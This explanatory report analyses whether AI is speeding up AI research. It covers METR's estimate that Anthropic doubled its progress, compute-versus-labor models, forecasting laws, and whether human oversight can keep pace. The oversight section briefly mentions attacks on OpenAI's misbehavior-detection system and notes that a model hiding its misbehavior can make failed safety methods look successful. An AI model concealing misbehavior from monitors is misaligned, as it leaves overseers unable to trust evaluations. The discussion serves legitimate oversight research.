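Trials, output counts and surveys would give different answers even if all were perfectly accurate. For example, an engineer who works 40 hours a week might spend 30 of them on her core tasks, which AI lets her do 1.5 times as fast, so she gets 45 hours' worth done. In the other 10 hours, she might build tools that would have taken 150 hours without AI but are worth only as much to her team as 20 hours of core work.

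A trial on her core tasks would measure a speedup of 1.5. Dividing the time all her work would have taken by hand by the time she spent gives (45 + 150) / 40, or about 4.9. Her labor uplift, which depends on the value of the work, is (45 + 20) / 40, or about 1.6. She could honestly give any of these numbers in a survey.

In Anthropic's research on its own staff, 27% of the work done with Claude consisted of tasks that people would not otherwise have done. Most employees said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work, so people still have to spend time checking much of what the AI produces.

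Measurement errors add to these differences. People refuse to do some tasks without AI, and the absence of those tasks from trials lowers the trials' estimates. Self-reports can be too high, as they were in 2025, perhaps because work feels faster when it takes less effort. The groups studied also differ. METR's first trial followed open-source developers using early-2025 tools on projects they knew well, whereas Anthropic's staff have early access to some of the strongest models and build their own tools around them.

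The value-based figure is the one that matters for measuring progress per hour, but no published trial has measured it inside a leading AI company. METR has also examined how much of the recent speedup in Anthropic's models is due to AI.

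## What explains the faster progress at Anthropic since October 2025?

METR estimates that Anthropic has been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the speedup. Karthik Tadepalli puts AI's share below half, because a company with more productive researchers would also give them more compute for experiments. AI's share depends on how fast Anthropic's research compute grew, which METR's public report does not give.

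### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from mid-August to late October 2026, and put in about as much work as two and a half full-time employees. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly for data analysis. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the team did not test any unreleased models and had not asked to.

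On November 5, METR reported that Anthropic's models were probably getting better at well-specified tasks at roughly double their pace between March 2024 and October 2025. Most but not all of the team agreed, and METR said that a multiple near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers speed up. Bot Mutiny reports that the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR also disclosed two possible sources of bias. It could lose future access to companies if it criticized redactions, and one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic while discussing a role there. That person declined the offer, and a colleague without the conflict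 reviewed the work.

### How solid is the doubling?

The main public evidence of the speedup is the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. This assumption sets the spacing of the scale. A model needs a smaller gain in capability to solve many more hard tasks if their difficulties are close together than if they are spread out. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Lewis's objection that capability scales lack equal steps therefore matters here, because the same test results are compatible with almost no acceleration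 and with a near tripling.

Including models from all developers lowered the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case the comparison with them is misleading and 1.9 may be closer to the truth. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also exaggerate the change, because the estimate compares the company with its own past.

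Unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting acceleration. METR dated them by when most Anthropic employees could use them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The newer internal models continue the steeper line, so the data no longer fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with the old rate of progress before and after it. He argues that the public models alone could still be described that way.

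This evidence all comes from tasks whose answers can be graded. METR considers the link to messier real-world work uncertain, and Anthropic's models are close to the maximum score on a growing number of its benchmarks. "Twice as fast" is a reasonable summary of the central estimate, but the evidence that progress sped up at all is much stronger than the evidence for any particular amount of speedup.

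### Why METR credits AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This counts against one of the explanations Todd found most plausible in the spring, an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not repeat. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but it guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026.

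The 80% is a share of the extra speed, not of all Anthropic's progress. If the old rate is 1 and the new rate is 1.9, AI supplies about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. Without that contribution, Anthropic would still be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Some interviews suggest how AI could have sped up progress. One researcher said that coding up a single idea used to take a day or two, so some experiments never happened, and that people try far more ideas now that AI writes the code. But another researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speedup, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. Most of the reported benefit comes from AI helping people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers described early signs of it doing so.

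Anthropic's own estimates are consistent with this. In a public report in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version had a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

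Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that the exact size of AI's effect was hard to determine. The result surprised some outside experts. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold labor uplift

If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as fast, because their work is only one input. Cotra tries to estimate how much faster. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence.

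Her calculation starts from effective compute, the product of training compute and the quality of the methods. The growth rates of the two factors add up:

growth of effective compute = growth of training compute + growth of methods

Training compute kept growing at about its old rate, so methods have to supply all of the extra growth. If methods and training compute each used to supply half of the total, methods must now supply three times as much as before to double it (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). If methods used to supply two thirds, they must now supply 2.5 times as much. Cotra considers this range of 2.5 to 3 reasonable, but she uses a wider range of 2 to 3 because METR's estimate is uncertain and AI may not account for all of the speedup.

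The next step goes from methods to labor. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and Cotra gives the two inputs equal weight:

speed at which methods improve ∝ labor^0.5 × research compute^0.5

If research compute only follows its previous trend, doubling the left side takes four times the labor and tripling it takes nine times, so the required labor uplift is between 4 and 9. This range depends somewhat on the weights. With a labor exponent of 0.55, the uplift would be between 3.5 and 7.4.

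Finally, Cotra allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labor. In a simple example, the quality of a laboratory's methods and its research effort both double every year, and methods that are twice as good take twice the effort to improve by a given percentage. The laboratory then starts improving its methods twice as fast. At first it needs twice the effort it would otherwise have used. After six months, its methods are 1.4 times as good as they would have been, so it needs 2.8 times the effort. After a year it needs four times. With equal weights on labor and compute, and no extra compute, labor has to rise by the square of these numbers, so the necessary uplift is 4 at the start, 8 after six months and 16 after a year.

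Cotra herself estimates an uplift of about 10 after several months of faster progress, though she calls this very uncertain. An uplift of 10 means every researcher does everything ten times as fast, which would achieve much more than hiring ten times as many people.

In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to her own estimate, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Kwa's estimate from merged code was only about 2.5 times in mid-2026. With a labor exponent of 0.55, an uplift of 2.5 would make methods improve 1.7 times as fast and overall progress 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast, which is near the bottom of METR's range. Staff may have become much more productive since then. But Cotra inferred her high uplift from METR's doubling instead of measuring it, so it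 is not further evidence that AI caused the doubling.

### Who bought the extra experiments?

Cotra assumes that research compute kept to its old path. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would have had a strong reason to increase it. He uses a model from Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

An extra unit of compute is worth more when researchers have more ideas to test. In this formula, its value is proportional to (labor / research compute)^0.55. If AI makes researchers K times as productive and the price of compute stays the same, the company should add compute until the ratio of labor to compute returns to its original level, which takes K times as much compute. Software progress then becomes K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast. Measured in doublings, labor contributes 55% of the increase and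 compute 45%.

Tadepalli applies this split to the 80% of the acceleration that METR credits to AI:

| Cause | METR | Tadepalli |
|---|---|---|
| AI labor | 80% | 44% |
| More research compute | | 36% |
| Everything else | 20% | 20% |

METR's finding about training compute does not contradict Tadepalli, since compute for experiments can grow faster without any change in the size of training runs. METR also expected no significant shortage of experiment compute over the following twelve months, from which Tadepalli infers that Anthropic can simply add more. Some of the interviews fit his account. One researcher said that code was no longer a bottleneck, leaving only ideas and compute.

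The argument also changes Cotra's result. If research compute rises along with labor, improving methods two to three times as fast requires an uplift of only 2 to 3, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. This uplift is close to Kwa's estimate, and no tenfold speedup is needed.

Part of the disagreement is about what it means for AI to cause a speedup. Suppose AI doubles researchers' productivity, the company responds by doubling research compute, and progress doubles. The AI alone would have raised progress 1.46-fold, and the compute alone 1.37-fold. But the company bought the compute because of the AI, so without AI there would have been no speedup. METR's 80% could be right if the question is what started the acceleration, while Tadepalli's 44% measures how much AI labor contributed directly. His number is more useful for deciding whether a limit on research compute would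 slow progress, and he thinks his result favors such limits.

### How far could research compute have grown?

Tadepalli acknowledges that extra compute probably gets more expensive, because the company must buy more chips or take them away from training and customers. His calculations for this case appear in Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of his post. AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of another unit of compute rose about 2.5-fold each time compute doubled. At that rate of increase, a doubling of labor productivity would justify only about 23% more compute. If labor and compute are complements, AI's share stays below 75% even when the cost rises fourfold with each doubling of compute.

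Anthropic may also have been slow to move compute to research. For this to explain an AI share of 80%, the company must have made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli would be "shocked" by that, because he believes leading laboratories think about compute allocation every month. He also does not accept that labor might have a much larger weight, such as 0.9. Companies spend more on research compute than on staff, and if they spend on each input in proportion to its contribution, labor's weight cannot be that high.

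These percentages are shares of the combined effect of AI labor and research compute. Multiplying them by METR's 80% gives shares of the whole acceleration, just as 55% became 44%.

Anthropic's accounts give some reason to doubt that research compute rose as much as would be optimal under the model. Its spending on compute and infrastructure grew about 4.1-fold per year from 2023 to 2025, and in the third quarter of 2026 it was less than 20% above that trend. By Epoch AI's estimate, development already took about 60% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. Doubling development spending relative to the trend would have taken slightly more than Anthropic's entire compute budget, leaving nothing for customers. But customers were probably using far more compute than before, since revenue in that quarter alone was more than three times that of all of 2025.

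These numbers are rough because Epoch AI's split is partly guesswork and spending in dollars does not show how many chips were paid for. Research could also have gained compute at the expense of final training runs. Still, the figures suggest that Anthropic made only part of the adjustment, which would put AI labor's share above 44%. If research compute was 15% above its old path, Cotra's method would give an initial uplift of about 3.5 to 8, instead of 4 to 9.

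### Does the acceleration feed itself?

A doubling of speed could be a one-time gain or the start of a loop in which better AI produces still better AI ever faster. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist and science fiction author Ramez Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself and expects very rapid progress. But he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, let alone run away.

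In the simplest version of such a loop, each gain in capability leads to another gain that is a fixed fraction of its size. The loop sustains itself if that fraction is at least 1. Naam's estimate would put the fraction between 0.1 and 0.2 now. An initial improvement of 10% would then lead to a further 1% to 2%, followed by much smaller gains, and the total would level off at 11% to 12.5%.

He argues that keeping up the pace takes exponentially growing resources, and that better AI may be necessary just to prevent a slowdown as ideas get harder to find. Cotra's calculation includes the same effect, but she and Naam disagree about whether AI can overcome it. In the example above, the uplift had to quadruple within a year to maintain the doubled pace, which works out to about a 2.2-fold rise over seven months. Anthropic's staff reported a median uplift of 4 in March 2026 and an average of 12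 in October, a threefold rise over the same length of time. That would leave room for further acceleration, but the polls used different questions and respondents, and neither measured the value of the work.

Naam published his argument in September, five weeks before METR's assessment. The AECI results have considerably weakened his point that there were no signs of acceleration. They do much less to weaken his argument that real research is harder than benchmarks, because the AECI is made of benchmarks. A doubled pace is also compatible with a weak feedback loop. Anthropic's compute and staff grew as its AI improved, so the usefulness of the newer models does not show that its AI could have improved as quickly without the added compute and staff. Naam says that he could be wrong, as forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and that the question needs better data.

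Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obstacle that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against Naam's view, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind METR's assessment.

### The missing numbers

How Anthropic's progress since October 2025 compares with its earlier progress depends on whether it is measured per year, per unit of compute, per dollar or per researcher-hour. The table compares the two periods, using METR's central estimate of 1.9 and assuming that AI gave researchers little help in the earlier one.

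| Denominator | Change in the input | Progress per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | | 1.9 times as high |
| Doubling of training compute | no faster growth | about 1.9 times as high |
| Doubling of compute spending | growth of about 4.6-fold per year, up from 4.1-fold | about 1.8 times as high |
| Hour of labor, at an uplift of 2.5 | 2.5-fold, plus any hiring | at least a quarter lower |
| Hour of labor, at an uplift of 10 | 10-fold, plus any hiring | at least four fifths lower |
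| Doubling of research compute | not in METR's public report | unknown |

Anthropic has become much better at turning training compute into capability. But its research has become less productive per unit of labor when AI's help is counted as labor, which is what one would expect if ideas are getting harder to find or experiments are in short supply.

The most important missing data is on research compute. Monthly figures since early 2024, separate from final training runs and customer use, would show how far it rose above its old path. If it did not rise above that path, Tadepalli's 36% falls to zero and AI labor accounts for the full 80%. If it rose in proportion to the uplift, his split holds. Anthropic has proposed compute allocation as one of three measurements that AI companies should publish, and has released a snapshot of its own, but a snapshot cannot show whether growth sped up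 after October 2025. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety work, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

METR's redacted estimates of algorithmic progress would replace Cotra's assumption that methods now improve two to three times as fast. A count of research staff, excluding sales and operations, would help test the claim that hiring was the main cause.

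Even with all of these, the weights of 0.55 and 0.45 would still be guesses. One of Whitfill and Wu's two versions of the same data implied that compute can easily replace labor, and the other implied that it cannot replace labor at all. Anthropic could learn more by giving randomly chosen teams extra compute, or access to a stronger model, and comparing how much each group improves its methods.

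## Which measure predicts best when the trends change?

As long as compute, spending and staff all grow at steady rates, a forecast based on the date alone works about as well as one based on any of them. If one of them speeds up or slows down, a good forecast has to use the inputs that drive progress. It is hard to tell from past data which inputs those are, because compute, spending and staff have mostly grown together.

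### Why the past cannot settle it

Suppose a laboratory's compute doubles twice a year and the time horizon of its models doubles three times a year. After t years:

doublings of compute = 2 × t

doublings of the time horizon = 3 × t

The horizon therefore doubles 1.5 times for every doubling of compute. A formula that predicts the horizon from the date and one that predicts it from compute both fit the past perfectly. So does a mixture, such as 1.5 × t plus 0.75 × doublings of compute. The formulas give different answers only once compute growth changes, and in this example compute growth halves after year 3.

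| End of year | Doublings of compute | Horizon doublings predicted from time | Horizon doublings predicted from compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 7 | 12 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 8 | 15 | 12 |

By the end of year 5 the two forecasts are three doublings apart, a factor of eight.

The real data look much like this. Whitfill and colleagues note that OpenAI's development compute and its models' time horizon grew at nearly the same rate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold per year from 2023 to 2025, and that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold per year. Real series also fluctuate around their trends, which provides some information, but real fluctuations are hard to tell from measurement errors.

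Longer records help less when each year closely resembles the one before. Douglas and Verstyuk had several decades of annual data, but for this reason they treated it as a small sample and did not use it to estimate the weights of compute and labor.

### Release date against training compute

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested date and compute as predictors on 38 language models and six benchmarks. They fitted each method to the earlier models and measured its error in predicting the scores of later ones. Some methods predicted benchmark scores directly from the date or compute. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, either a score derived from several benchmarks or a rating based on which answers users preferred, and then used it to predict the benchmark scores.

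| What the method predicts | Typical error from training compute | Typical error from release date |
|---|---|---|
| All models, directly | 10.2 points | 14.6 points |
| Record-setting models, directly | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Record-setting models, through a general benchmark score | 10.5 | 8.2 |
| Record-setting models, through user ratings | 19.7 | 9.5 |

Compute predicted better across all models because companies release small and large models in the same month, and the release date doesn't distinguish them. Among record-setting models, compute and methods both improve with time, so the date reflects both, including the better methods that training FLOP doesn't measure.

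Those errors are noisy because few models set records. The test also covered a period of rapid growth in compute, so it cannot show which method would stay accurate if that growth slowed. Pimpale and colleagues used release dates for their own forecasts of the best models, partly because most leading developers no longer publish their training compute.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

Researchers have faced the same problem with older technologies. Under the general form of Moore's law, a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, which goes back to a 1936 study of airplane manufacturing, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production (the total number of units ever made) doubles.

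Moore: cost = a × e^(−m × time)

Wright: cost = b × (cumulative production)^(−w)

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) compared these and other laws on 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware and energy, using 10 to 39 years of data for each. They fitted each law to the data up to a past date, then compared its forecasts with what happened next.

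Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was nearly as good. Under both laws, the square root of the logarithmic error typically grew by about 2.5% per year. Errors grew slightly faster under Moore's law, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance. The technology being forecast mattered about ten times as much as the choice of law.

The economist Devendra Sahal had already explained why the two laws might predict equally well. If cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g, Wright's law makes cost fall exponentially with time at rate m = w × g, so the two laws give identical forecasts. For example, in the solar panel data from *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017), prices fell by about 11% per year while cumulative production grew by about 37% per year. On a logarithmic scale these rates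 are 0.121 and 0.318, and their ratio is 0.38. Estimating w directly also gives 0.38, which means that prices fall by about 23% each time cumulative production doubles.

Nagy and colleagues found that production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, so they had too few exceptions to tell the laws apart. They also tried a formula that combined time with cumulative production. It fitted past data well but made large, erratic errors on new data. A formula that attributes AI progress partly to time and partly to compute could fail in the same way.

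Other evidence is mixed. Lafond and colleagues found that Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's on 51 products, even though they gave it the true future production figures, which a real forecaster would not have. They cite an earlier study in which Wright's law did far better than Moore's. Another study they cite counts against Wright's law, because costs kept falling exponentially in fields where patent output, a stand-in for experience, did not grow exponentially.

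Moore's and Wright's laws can also underestimate progress. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review, describes a comparison of expert forecasts with forecasts from both laws for six energy technologies. All of them tended to underestimate how fast costs would fall.

### How far ahead a trend can see

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of a Moore's law forecast should be. They treat progress as a steady drift plus random yearly shocks that never fade, so a forecast starts from the latest value instead of returning to an old trend line. The expected squared error, on a logarithmic scale, is:

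K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of a yearly shock, m is the number of past yearly changes used, and τ is the number of years ahead. In the last bracket, τ comes from future shocks adding up, and τ²/m comes from estimating the drift with too little data. The τ²/m term is the larger one in long forecasts. With six past changes, the typical error is about 1.4 times K after one year and 3.9 times K after five.

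Across 53 technologies, the ones that improved faster were also less predictable. The cost of geothermal electricity fell by about 5% per year, and a typical year was within about two percentage points of that. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by more than half per year, but a typical year missed the average by a factor of more than two. AI's time horizon is growing sevenfold per year, which is faster than any of these technologies improved. This is a reason to expect large forecast errors, although the pattern may not carry over because time horizon is not a cost.

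Lafond and colleagues derived the matching formula for Wright's law. Leaving out the correction for small samples, it is:

K² × (τ + (τ²/m) × f²/(p² + v²))

Here p is the average past growth rate of cumulative production, f is its future growth rate, and v measures how much past growth varied from year to year. If growth never changes, f equals p and v is zero, so the formula reduces to the one for Moore's law. If past growth varied by as much as its average, the second term halves. Uneven growth shows how costs respond when production changes, so forecasters could learn more from a few years of uneven growth in AI compute than from another decade of smooth growth.

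Lafond and colleagues conclude that Moore's law predicts as well as Wright's law when conditions stay the same, and is more convenient. Wright's law is better for judging policies that change production, provided that production causes costs to fall. Likewise, a trend in AI progress over calendar time can't predict the effect of a cap on chips.

### What could separate the inputs in AI

A slowdown in compute growth would be the most direct test. Whitfill and colleagues expect growth in the time horizon to slow in proportion, whereas the calendar trend implies no change. If a shortage of electricity delayed new data centers and progress then slowed, that would be good evidence that compute drives progress. But if investors cut budgets because new models had disappointed them, compute growth and progress would both slow, and the disappointing models would have caused the slowdown in compute.

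Causation between compute and capability runs in both directions. More compute produces better models, but better models also bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips. Some of the historical correlation between the two therefore reflects the effect of capability on compute. Wright's law, which says that costs fall as cumulative production grows, has the same weakness, because cheaper products sell more and so increase production.

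Differences between companies offer a second kind of evidence. Mertens and colleagues sorted models into three release periods and estimated the effect of compute within each period and developer. Models near the top of the range used 1,321 times as much compute as models near the bottom. Differences in compute explained 32% of the variation in scores across all models and 45% among the major developers. Progress shared by the whole field over time explained only 3% to 10%.

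So among models in general, compute is a much better predictor than the date of how good a model will be. But it leaves a great deal unexplained. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft 60 times as much. Even after they adjusted for developer and period, the models near the top of the efficiency range used compute 41 times as effectively as those near the bottom. The companies also did not receive their chips at random. If the most skilled developers attract the most money, some of the apparent effect of compute may come from their skill.

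Developers who copy stronger models depend partly on compute that somebody else paid for, which would also complicate a comparison of countries with unequal access to chips.

AI labor may already be breaking the old pattern, because it lets research labor grow much faster than the compute left for experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic's progress has accelerated since October 2025 without faster growth in training compute. This is evidence against forecasting from training compute alone, but the effects of AI labor and research compute can't yet be separated.

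*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes a cheap substitute for an experiment: asking a laboratory's research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If they expect little from either alone but a lot from both, the inputs are complements, and a forecast based on only one of them will become inaccurate when the two stop growing together. The answers would be opinions, and staff have misjudged the effects of AI before.

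### If AI research feeds itself

A forecast based on compute would fail badly if AI could keep speeding up its own development without more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls this "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that growth gets faster while compute and human staff stay fixed. It requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1:

(gain in methods per unit of research effort) × (gain in research effort per unit of capability) × (gain in capability per unit of better methods) > 1

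The paper sets the first quantity at 1, assuming that methods and research inputs both tripled each year. For the third, it estimates that doubling the efficiency of methods adds about 4.5 ECI points. For that gain to be just enough to produce the next doubling, each point must raise research effort by about 15%, so that 4.5 points roughly double it.

The actual gain per point seems smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model available when Anthropic launched its coding agent in February 2025. If AI made researchers four times as productive over that span, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point raised their productivity by about 9%. That gives the loop a little over half the strength it needs, a much smaller shortfall than Naam's factor of 5 to 10.

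Reasonable changes to the inputs can change this result substantially in either direction. The fourfold figure is probably too high, and with a weight of 0.55 on labor, the 9% falls to about 5%. But if methods improve tenfold per year, which was Ho's best guess, while research inputs still triple, the threshold drops from 15% to about 7%, and 9% would be enough to meet it. The 9% is also an average over more than a year in which AI became increasingly useful, so the latest points may be worth more.

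An acceleration could also be real but short-lived. Suppose training has two steps that each account for half of its cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times cheaper cuts the total from 100 to 55, but doing so again cuts it only to 50.5. Someone who extrapolated from the first improvement would expect far too much from the second.

Tadepalli, in his October paper on efficiency and capability, separates two kinds of improvement that a single index combines. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of inference compute. If only efficiency improved, the tasks that still needed people would hold everything up. If only capability improved, a fixed number of chips would have to cover more and more tasks. Acceleration at constant compute therefore needs both of these ratios to exceed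 1:

efficiency return = growth of efficiency / growth of research inputs

capability return = rate at which the human-only share shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research inputs)

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. Tadepalli estimates the shrinking share of work that only humans can do from METR's time horizons and task lengths. Under his central assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work.

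His central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations that varied the inputs. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. The more robust result is that the return was lower for efficiency than for capability in 80% of the simulations.

Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, while knowing the exact growth rate of the time horizon would remove almost none. The cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance, adjusted for falling chip prices, may therefore be a better guide to a coming acceleration than the better-known trend in time horizon.

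Tadepalli's model leaves out compute for experiments, which could change the answer completely. Whitfill and Wu include it in theirs. If labor and research compute are complements, a lack of compute for experiments soon limits even an unlimited supply of AI researchers. Progress would then run away only if ideas became easier to find as methods improved, in which case even a fixed human staff would be enough. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible. If labor and compute are substitutes, AI labor can sustain the acceleration as long as ideas do not get harder to find too quickly. They could not determine from their data which case applies.

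The measures would give very different results during such an acceleration. If a laboratory's index rose by 10 points one year and 15 the next while its compute, spending and staff stayed fixed, progress per year and per human hour would both rise by half. Progress per doubling of compute or spending would be undefined, because neither grew. If total research effort, counting AI labor, doubled in the first year and grew 2.8-fold (1.5 doublings) in the second, progress per doubling of research effort would be 10 points in both years.

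A forecast based on total research effort would have worked in both years, but it is the hardest to make. It requires the right weights for people, AI labor and experiments, and most of the necessary data are private.

### When each denominator works and fails

Any forecast based on an input also needs a forecast of that input, which can be wrong even if the relationship with progress holds.

| Denominator | Predicts well when | How it fails |
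|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | Compute, staff and AI's contribution keep growing at their old rates | Misses a change in any input until weaker or stronger models than expected come out |
| Training compute | Models use similar methods, and experiments grow in step with training | Misses gains from better methods, extra experiments and copying stronger models |
| Development compute | Experiments are the main limit on research | Forecasts too little progress if AI labor improves methods without more chips |
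| Spending | Prices stay on trend, and research keeps a steady share of the budget | Mistakes higher prices or more customers for more research |
| Human research hours | Compute per researcher and help from AI change little | Forecasts too little progress when AI takes over research work, and too much when hiring outpaces compute |
| Total research effort, including AI labor and experiments | The weights are right, and ideas get harder to find at a steady rate | Forecasts too much progress when one input or one unautomated task becomes a bottleneck |

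## Which measure shows whether oversight can keep pace?

No single measure shows this, because time limits some kinds of oversight and staff or computing power limits others. Lawmaking takes years, so a useful measure for it is how many times AI capability doubles in one legislative cycle. Human review falls behind when AI produces work faster than people can check it. In open-source AI projects, reviewers now write less than half as many comments per line of code as in early 2024.

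### What limits each kind of oversight

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight of AI development as understanding the work and using that understanding to control it. The "oversight gap" is the difference between the oversight the work needs and the oversight people achieve. Hiring more reviewers doesn't necessarily close the gap, because a company may have the staff and tools to check something and still skip the check to save time or money.

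| Kind of oversight | Main limits | How it falls behind |
|---|---|---|
| Laws and standards | Calendar time | Models change a great deal before a rule takes effect |
| Testing before release | Weeks of work by specialists | New models arrive faster than testers can examine them |
| Human review of AI's work | Reviewers' hours | AI output grows faster than those hours |
| Automated monitoring | Compute and reliability | AI activity grows faster than the error rate falls |
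| Safety research | Labor and compute | AI speeds up other research more |

Testing needs people who are hard to find. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for detecting misbehavior by its models, and METR reports that they found several new weaknesses. Tests also become less useful as models improve. Chan and colleagues note that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of all of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations, which then could no longer show whether a later model was more dangerous. Testing before release can also come too late. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, notes that companies often use new models for their own AI research before releasing them.

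AI can help safety research, but perhaps less than it helps other research. Chan and colleagues point out that progress in safety is harder to measure, partly because a model that hides its misbehavior can make a failed safety method look successful. Suppose AI makes safety researchers twice as productive and other researchers three times as productive. Safety research would then advance faster per year than before, but its output relative to other research would fall by a third. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the productivity gains of safety teams with those of other teams.

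### Doublings per response cycle

A simple test for slow institutions is:

doublings per cycle = length of the response cycle / doubling time of capability

At METR's long-run rate, the time horizon doubles every seven months, so it grows 11-fold (3.4 doublings) over a two-year legislative cycle. At the rate since 2023, a doubling every 129 days, it grows 50-fold (5.7 doublings). If legislators start drafting when the best models can do software tasks that take a person a 40-hour week, the finished law will apply to models that can do tasks that take a person about 11 weeks at the slower rate, or a full working year at the faster one.

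The Epoch Capabilities Index gives similar numbers. Epoch AI found that the best models gained about 8 points per year before April 2024 and about 15 points per year afterwards. Over two years, that is 16 points at the earlier rate or 30 at the later one, which is 3.2 or 6 doublings of the time horizon at five points per doubling.

Outside reviews are much quicker. METR published its review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on May 8, and its review of part of the August report on October 20. These delays of two to three months are half to two thirds of the doubling time at the recent rate.

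The response cycle starts only when someone outside the company can see what the model does. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, a two-year legislative process ends 27 months, or 6.4 doublings, after that internal use began.

A law can still be useful when the number is high. A general duty to test for dangerous capabilities becomes outdated more slowly than a list of specific tests. But a whole approach can also become outdated. Several US states recently passed laws that require AI companies to describe their safety practices publicly. Anthropic supported these laws, but its *Policy on the AI Exponential* argues that progress is now so fast that transparency alone is not enough.

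The test also covers only one law at a time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years, forcing governments to make many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. If a century of progress took four years, a two-year legislative process would span 50 years of change at the old pace, and legislators would face many such problems at once.

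### When reviewers fall behind

Human review depends on the volume of work more than on how capable the AI is:

backlog tomorrow = backlog today + new work − work reviewed

The 50 engineers at a hypothetical company wrote a total of 10,000 lines of code a day before they had AI. Each can spend two hours a day on review and carefully read 400 lines an hour, so together they can check 40,000 lines a day.

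| Output compared with before AI | Lines per day | Review capacity used | Daily growth of backlog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 10,000 | 25% | none |
| 2 times | 20,000 | 50% | none |
| 4 times | 40,000 | 100% | none |
| 8 times | 80,000 | 200% | 40,000 lines |

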